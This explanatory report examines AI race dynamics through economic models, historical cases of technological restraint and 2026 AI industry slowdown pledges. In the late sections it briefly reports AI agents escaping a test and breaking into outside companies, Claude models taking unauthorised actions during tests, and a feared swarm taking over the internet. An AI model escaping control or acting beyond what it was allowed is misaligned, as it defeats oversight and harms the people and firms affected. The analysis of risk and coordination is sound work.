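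Gan's method partly guarantees that the contest will look important, because Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. Discounting and the hazard externality explain a threshold of only 0.75 per cent, so the contest had to account for the other 7.5 percentage points. The result therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make companies that know the danger race this fast. Companies that underestimated the danger might race just as fast for a much smaller prize.

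The answer also depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent. The contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20 per cent if Gan removes it second, and 44 per cent on average. The companies would still choose a much slower pace together, putting 0.72 per cent of compute into capability research. The takeoff period would last about 48 months by the same formula for arrival dates.

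Compute doubles more than eleven times in 69 months, so by the end even a research share of 0.06 per cent is more compute than the company's entire stock at the start. This growth is an assumption of the model. Investors might not keep paying for it if the AI models they were financing improved so slowly, and slower growth in compute would change the whole timetable.

The common rule also maximises only the companies' joint payoff. It leaves out customers who would have to wait for better AI and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

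### Where the calibration breaks down

If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, companies never settle on a research share of 50 per cent, however strong the contest. The same total danger falls within fewer months, so the loss from each month of exposure is higher (6.4 per cent instead of 2.6 for a nine-month takeoff), which makes delay less attractive. A company whose rivals spent half their compute on capability research would do better to almost stop, or to go as fast as it could, than to match them. With the contest at its original strength, companies facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put everything except the safety share into capability research. Takeoffs this short are within the range of current forecasts. Those from the AI Futures Project, which Gan cites, have medians of 9 to 18 months.

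The calibration also fails if the full-speed chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the hazard externality alone then push companies past the 50 per cent share, even if being first brings no prize. At a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, for example, the value of a month is 0.63 per cent. That is below the 0.75 per cent a racing company requires even without a contest, but above the 0.25 per cent required under a common rule.

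Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, for which Gan argues the figure should be higher. Still, executives who shared the researchers' view could hurry even without a strong fear of losing to a rival.

### More safety research, more speed

Companies in Gan's model offset part of a gain in safety by going faster. If every company had to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety instead of 5, racing companies would raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, but with the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

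More productive safety research has a similar effect. If researchers learned 25 per cent faster and companies kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent. But the companies would speed up, so it would fall only to 66 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, could reduce the danger without slowing the race.

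### How many companies?

In Gan's model, each added company is another rival that could win the prize, and each company also counts a smaller share of the hazard. Two companies put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research, take about 28 months and run a 53 per cent risk. Four companies put in the maximum of 95 per cent, take about 15 months and run an 81 per cent risk. These figures assume that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each new company adds its own hazard, companies may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan tried, from one company to five.

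*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines what happens when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, each of which divides its share between developing AGI faster and making it safer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper finds that splitting the industry moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

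They also find that above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI is worth 5 to its developer if it is safe and −30 to everyone if it is not, and that it is unsafe one time in five. Building it is then worth −2 on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30). But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −6. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that companies suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This is one possible explanation for why the heads of AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

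Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. With few companies, extra resources can leave more room for safety work. A limit on compute could therefore increase the danger in a small industry and reduce it in a crowded one.

Economists disagree about whether more rivals always means more danger. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also found cases where extra teams lowered the risk. The case that merging two of five companies would reduce the danger is therefore weaker than the case that having any rival at all creates pressure.

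Competition can even make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. An advantage to being first can make them deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a company may wait for a rival to try the technology and reveal whether it is safe. If companies hold back for this reason, too few enter the market.

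### Restraint by one company, or openness by all

If one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, putting only 0.06 per cent of its compute into capability research, its rivals slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If one company instead cuts its research share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do so. The single company then achieves a slightly larger fraction of the joint improvement, about 30 per cent.

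UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which one company's credible promise of caution leads its competitors to slow down too and can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, the competitors' response depends on the stakes. With three companies, a small act of restraint by one makes its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main example is exactly at this threshold, so a small change in the assumed prize would determine whether rivals slow down or speed up. A promise has to be credible in both models, and in Gan's each company would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement on the common pace.

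Full publication also removes the temptation. If every company publishes its capability research immediately, they all build on the same work and nobody can get ahead. Each company's research then speeds up the whole industry, so the company has to weigh the whole industry's hazard against the benefit of finishing sooner. In the model, the companies then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

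This is an ideal case. A company that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out the help that published research would give foreign rivals. The model's hazard covers only AI that escapes its developers' control, not the danger that criminals or hostile governments would use the published research.

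### Rivals who can respond

In Gan's model, companies choose one research share and keep it for the whole period. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any moment and respond to what they see each other do. Danger begins above a safety threshold, which rises at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. A company's profits grow at a rate *α* when it advances at top speed and shrink at a rate *β* when its rival does.

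If both companies race instead of both keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard of racing is lower than this, both prefer a race, and no promise or penalty between them will produce restraint. This is the Deadlock case from the first section.

At intermediate hazards, up to (1 − *g*)*α*, the game resembles a stag hunt. Racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both companies prefer pacing. Each can keep to the threshold because it knows that if it abandons it, the other will race too. Above that limit, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

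Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, pacing together is worth 0.40 to each company and racing together 0.345, measured against its initial rate of profit. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340. That is only 1.5 per cent less than it gets when both race, but the loss is enough to keep both companies racing, even though each would do better if they paced together.

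Faster safety progress and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain, but neither necessarily rules out a race. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

In this model, unlike in Gan's, companies can hold each other to a slower pace without a regulator. The gap between 18 and 69 months may therefore be too large for companies that can observe and respond to each other. Observing rivals is difficult, though, because AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. If the safety threshold rises at half of top speed, a company that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate hazards, companies keep to the slower pace only if the delay before detection is short enough.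 Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten this delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that can stop but never restart. In their model, the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival stood still. In one example of ordinary competition between two manufacturers, that point is at most 15 per cent further than a company would go if its rival had never advanced. Rivalry therefore need not produce a gap as large as Gan's, even when the danger is shared.

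Slow detection can remove this limit. A company that stops falls behind its rival until the rival learns that it has stopped. If that takes too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and catastrophe is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if each company thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection can also make things worse at first, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

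The table sets out the main differences between these models.

| Model | What companies choose | What makes restraint hard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | One research share for the whole takeoff period | The prize for leading, and danger that falls on rivals | 18 months in a race, 69 under a common rule |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Speed at every moment | Low hazard, or capabilities that rivals cannot see | Racing at low hazard, either outcome in the middle, no constant racing at high hazard |
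| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Slow detection and low trust | A limited race if stops are visible, possibly an endless one if they are not |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | Many companies sharing a fixed pool | Faster arrival and more danger as the industry splits |
| Choi and colleagues | When to deploy | An advantage to being first | Deployment too early, or too little if companies wait for rivals to experiment |

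## Did rivalry override caution in earlier dangerous technologies?

In some of the models above, a race ends once each side sees that the other has stopped. The Allies kept racing to build the first atomic bomb after Germany had dropped out. American scientists had pushed for the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the bomb, mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. German officials decided against an industrial effort in 1942, but the Allies did not know that.

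### The atomic bomb without a German rival

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. By the end of 1944, he had learned that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project. The profile *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying they had done so "a long time before". He left Los Alamos that Christmas. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

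In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat also recalled that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies.

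Organised dissent came late. On 1 June 1945, a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017). Ten days later, a group of project scientists in Chicago replied with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They argued that using it on a city without warning would destroy the trust needed for international control. They expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and thought other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

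The Chicago scientists also argued that, even if control was hopeless and a race inevitable, the United States should delay its start, because in five or six years it could have a large stockpile while rivals were still guessing whether a bomb was possible. The government rejected the advice and bombed Japan without delay. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone with the authority to stop the bombing agonised beforehand over whether to go ahead. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, close to what the scientists had predicted. Their plan seems unlikely to have prevented it, since the Soviet project was already under way and had spies inside the American one.

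### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Washington debated whether to build a much more powerful weapon. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", uses that explosion to fuse light ones, and designers can make it more powerful by adding cheap fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

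None of the eight advisers present supported developing the hydrogen bomb. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of success within five years at better than even, so the advisers were not dismissing the weapon as impractical. Six thought that nobody should ever build it, because it could become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They expected existing instruments to detect any test that broke the pledge. All eight favoured making more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield.

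The six also argued on strategic grounds that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets built the Super and used it, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. In terms of the game tables, they thought the United States would lose little by holding back even if its rival did not. Supporters of the Super, including the physicist Edward Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, thought holding back would lose the country a great deal. They expected the Soviets to succeed eventually whatever America did, and said that restraint would make the United States a second-class power at best.

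The State Department officials who advised on the decision sided with the bomb's supporters. One of them, Gordon Arneson, recalled in a Truman Library interview that they agreed "there really wasn't any choice", since the Soviets would certainly build the bomb if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950, three months after the advisers reported, President Truman ordered work to continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that neither government ever raised the question with the other.

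Supporters were right that the Soviets wanted a hydrogen bomb. A group that included Andrei Sakharov had been studying one since June 1948, according to AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Within four days of Truman's order, the Soviet leadership discussed how to speed up the work, and it approved a full programme on 26 February, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, a history that draws on Soviet documents. The advisers had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would succeed within ten years, but they succeeded in six.

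The supporters' other claim, that restraint would have been disastrous, is weaker. York (1975), who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, worked out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what might have happened if Truman had refused and the Soviets had gone ahead. He assumed that the United States would have started a crash programme after the large Soviet test of August 1953, which got part of its energy from fusion.

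| Course of events | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in York's worst case, the United States would have been about five months behind the Soviet Union. A country needs years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal, and America already had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, broadly agrees, noting that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union 200. But he asks whether Teller and Stanislaw Ulam would have found the crucial design without the programme Truman ordered. If they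 had needed longer, York's American dates are too early.

York thought the Soviet bomb would probably have come later without the American test of 1952, which showed that a much better design existed. Goncharov's account partly supports this. A month after that test, the head of the Soviet project told his scientists to make every effort. After a second American test, in March 1954, they concluded that an effective method must exist and found it within weeks. But they had begun looking for a design of that type before the 1952 test, so American restraint might have delayed them by less than York thought. OpenAI's release of o1 seems to have given its competitors the same kind of clue that a better method existed.

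York thought the chance that American restraint would have led to a lasting agreement was much less than even. Still, trying would have had little downside, but Truman's government did not seek an agreement.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American analysts thought the Soviets might be building missiles in a crash programme, and politicians began to warn of a "missile gap". According to a CIA study (1975), the dispute lasted until the analysts got good information in late 1961.

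The table compares forecasts that different parts of the American government made in 1960 with a joint estimate from September 1961. The forecasts are recorded in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the joint estimate is *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department later published.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
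|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

The Air Force's forecast of Soviet ICBMs for 1961 was at least eight times too high by the later estimate. The analysts had assumed that the Soviets would build their first ICBM in quantity. But it was cumbersome, and the Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few while they developed a smaller one. Americans were racing to match a large ICBM force, but the Soviet threat came mainly from the 250 to 300 launchers built for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe.

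Soviet secrecy made the error possible, and boasting encouraged it. Arneson cites Nikita Khrushchev's later admission that he had refused inspections because they would have shown how weak his country was. A government may therefore hide its programme because it is behind, while its rival concludes from the secrecy that the programme is ahead.

The forecasts also matched the interests of the people making them. The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, gave the highest figures and still put the Soviet force at about 50 after the September estimate. That doesn't prove bad faith, since all the services had poor evidence. Rendall and colleagues compare such episodes to the AI industry's lobbying about China, because in both cases groups with privileged information stood to gain from a more competitive policy.

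President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap existed and resisted demands for a much larger missile force. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and in March 1961 asked Congress to speed up missile production. The new estimate did not reverse the build-up, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary since 1961, said that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

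### Biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. The biologist Matthew Meselson had urged the government to give them up, and an official review had found them slow and unpredictable in war. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had a reason to discourage a weapon that poorer countries could afford. It had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

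Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded about two years after the signing. The treaty gave nobody a right to inspect. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

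Soviet officials misjudged their rival too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no programme. By then the Soviets had spent nearly two decades competing with an American programme that no longer existed. In the hydrogen bomb case, by contrast, the rival really was working on the weapon. The two cases suggest that unilateral restraint is unlikely to persuade a suspicious rival unless the rival can check it.

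### The test ban

Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout across the world. After an American test in 1954 contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, scientists and members of the public campaigned for a ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated. The pause, which no treaty required, lasted 34 months. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The Soviet tests soon included the largest bomb ever made, of about 50 megatons.

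The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to police a complete ban on nuclear tests. Underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviets would accept no more than three. In August 1963 the three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' borders. All three have kept to the ban. France and China did not sign, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

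The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the arms race, because the signatories replaced the banned tests with underground ones.

### Pauses in biology

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that laboratory bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer might infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American work, issued detailed rules in June 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, after none of the feared accidents had occurred.

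Competition strained the rules almost at once. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The rules did not legally bind private companies, and the first of the new biotechnology firms had opened in 1976.

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other microbe in ways that may make it more dangerous, often to learn how a pandemic might begin. In January 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, leading flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH halted 21 projects but later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing individual proposals.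 In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension while officials wrote a stricter policy.

Restraint on germline editing, which makes genetic changes that a child can pass on, has relied mainly on national laws and professional disapproval. At a summit in December 2015, scientists called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before they had settled questions of safety and won broad public agreement. Less than three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Commercial interest has since grown. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

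Scientists have tried to stop mirror life at a much earlier stage. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such a cell, argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one. They thought the first was at least ten years away.

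| Restraint | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing moratorium | November 1958 to September 1961 | 34 months |
| Recombinant DNA pause | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months |
| H5N1 researchers' voluntary pause | January 2012 to January 2013 | 12 months |
| US gain-of-function funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | 38 months |

None of these temporary stops lasted much more than three years. The limits on American biological weapons and on testing in the atmosphere, which lasted for decades, had no end date and did not depend on a further agreement. The testing moratorium ended because one side abandoned it. The biology pauses ended when officials or scientists had written rules to replace them, so their short duration does not necessarily mean they failed.

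### What separates the cases

Military value explains much of the pattern. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought the country did not need, and the test ban let its members keep improving their bombs. Truman's advisers were asking him to forgo the hydrogen bomb, which most of his officials believed could decide a war. But military value is partly a matter of judgment, since American and Soviet leaders had the same biology available and reached opposite conclusions about its use.

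Verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping a commitment, helped the test ban and was missing from the Biological Weapons Convention. It wasn't enough to stop development of the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi reasonably expected to detect a Soviet test. But the Soviets would have done years of hidden work before a test, and officials who feared falling behind did not want to wait until then to start their own. Verification is more reassuring if it reveals a violation while there is still time to respond.

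Having few competitors made agreement easier but did not ensure restraint. Only two countries competed over missiles and hydrogen bombs. Many more laboratories worked on recombinant DNA, but a large share of them depended on NIH funding and cared about the opinion of the same colleagues. The NIH could in effect impose a common rule by threatening to withdraw grants, while no comparable body had power over the United States and the Soviet Union.

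The cost of developing a technology affects who can go ahead when others hold back. The Manhattan Project needed enormous factories, so few countries could follow quickly, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small team and standard laboratory equipment. Low costs make a ban harder to enforce, but people who have paid for an expensive project want something in return. Franck and colleagues felt they had to answer the argument that taxpayers would expect the bomb to be used.

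Commercial stakes were low in most of the cases where restraint held. Berg and his colleagues called for their pause before a biotechnology industry existed, and no one sells mirror bacteria. But the absence of a market does not guarantee restraint. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb even though its opponents pointed out that it had no foreseeable civilian use.

### Can these cases tell us about AI?

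The cases in a list like this can be chosen to support either answer. Historians write about the hydrogen bomb because governments built it, and a weapon that officials quietly decided not to pursue may leave little record. The cases of restraint are biased the other way. Asilomar, for example, is famous among scientists because it went well. We therefore can't tell how often rivalry overrides caution by counting the cases on each side.

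The other objection is that AI differs from all of these earlier technologies. It has both military uses and a huge market. Companies are doing most of the development, and a stolen model, unlike a plutonium factory, can be copied. Most of the researchers who paused their experiments in 1974 gave up a few months of one line of work, but a company that stopped developing frontier AI might lose its investors and staff.

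Both objections are fair, and they rule out using the cases to estimate the odds of an AI slowdown. The cases can still test general claims. The American renunciation of 1969 is a counterexample to the claim that countries never give up a weapon while a rival might be building it, and Biopreparat is a counterexample to the claim that a signed treaty is enough to stop a weapons programme. Comparing the two superpowers' biological programmes also partly avoids the problem of unlike technologies, because the two countries made different decisions about the same technology.

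Governments and their advisers have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. Allied scientists overestimated Germany, American analysts overestimated Soviet missiles, and Soviet officials believed that a closed American biological programme was still running. But the Soviet atomic bomb astonished most American officials in 1949, and Western governments greatly underestimated Biopreparat. A government that hears it is losing an AI race therefore has good reason to ask for evidence, but it would be just as unwise to assume that its rival is making no progress.

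AI also differs from the hydrogen bomb in a way that could make restraint easier. The bomb's opponents mostly feared what governments would do with it, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI race adds the danger of losing control of the technology, which would threaten the winner as well. Similar fears motivated the biologists who paused their own work in 1974 and those who now oppose mirror life. These biologists could act before they had customers or a military sponsor, whereas the companies building frontier AI already have both.

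## Does commercial pressure override caution at AI companies?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. They added that the world might need more time, but that competition pushes companies and countries "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

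The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down, rather than asking their own employers to slow down. They had support from company leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

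These people see the pressure from the inside, so the fact that so many of them agree it exists is some evidence that it does. But they also have a motive to believe it, because a company that could not slow down alone would not be to blame for carrying on. The companies' behavior when caution puts them at a disadvantage is better evidence.

### The calls of September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI behave as people intend), then echoed the warning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month reported that Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though Hubinger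 considered current models low-risk.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that progress had sped up since the summer as AI did more of the work of building AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

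Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

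Endorsing a slower pace doesn't commit anyone to a particular speed. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. His description fits a stag hunt better, since assurance alone doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. If the executives want only assurance, they should welcome inspections of their own companies as well as their rivals'.

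By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, Digital Market Reports wrote that month. People who resign over safety give up well-paid jobs to speak out, which makes them more credible than executives with shares to sell. But two resignations don't show how many of the colleagues who stayed agree. A warning about danger also doesn't prove that commercial pressure is the cause, since a company can also be careless or wrong about the risk.

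### What the companies slowed down

OpenAI had slowed some of its work before any of the September calls. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, and in August it was pausing frontier training and shifting resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

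So a company can slow down alone, at least for a while. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the employees' statement, but OpenAI's first pause seems to have been a response to the breach itself. A company whose agents have just hacked other firms must also consider lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, so pausing may be profitable as well as cautious.

The US government also imposed some of the delays when it restricted several new models during the summer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, July 2026). A list of late releases would therefore overstate how cautious the companies chose to be.

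Anthropic's decision of 30 November is harder to explain away. Amodei announced that the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had also held back some releases because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training,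 urges AI guardrails*).

In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would add a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and six weeks is a small part of that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the November measures a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

Another of the November measures gives a rough idea of how much competition limits Anthropic's caution. Amodei proposed that companies should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a wait of 14 days, between about a sixth and a quarter of what he proposed for everyone. Part of the gap may be ordinary caution about an untested rule, since Anthropic calls its version an experiment. But one would expect such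 a gap from a company that believes in restraint and fears the disadvantage of going first. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic took much the same view in June, when it called for a way to coordinate a pause and argued that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less.

AI companies kept releasing new models despite the calls for a slower pace. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by then. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI capabilities had been rising at a steady rate, with its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, above the trend (Decrypt, October 2026). Much of the work on these models probably came before the pledges, so these facts don't show that the pledges were empty. A delay that began in November would not affect releases until some time in 2027.

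### Investors, customers and compute

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when their leaders called for restraint. OpenAI then said it would not go public in 2026, while it continued its safety work (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them.

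Selling shares doesn't oblige a company to hurry and can pay for safety research, but it brings in investors who expect a return. The test is how the share price moves when a company slows down, and the results so far are mixed. AI stocks fell in the days after the September calls. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found that the pledges had also unsettled some of the companies' customers. But when Anthropic announced its delay in November, its shares rose about 7 per cent as the market opened.

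The two reactions are compatible. In September investors faced a possible slowdown of the whole industry, while in November they faced only a short delay at one company, and that delay may have reassured them about the company's security. One morning's price is weak evidence, though, because rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI, and some buyers may have been betting on those.

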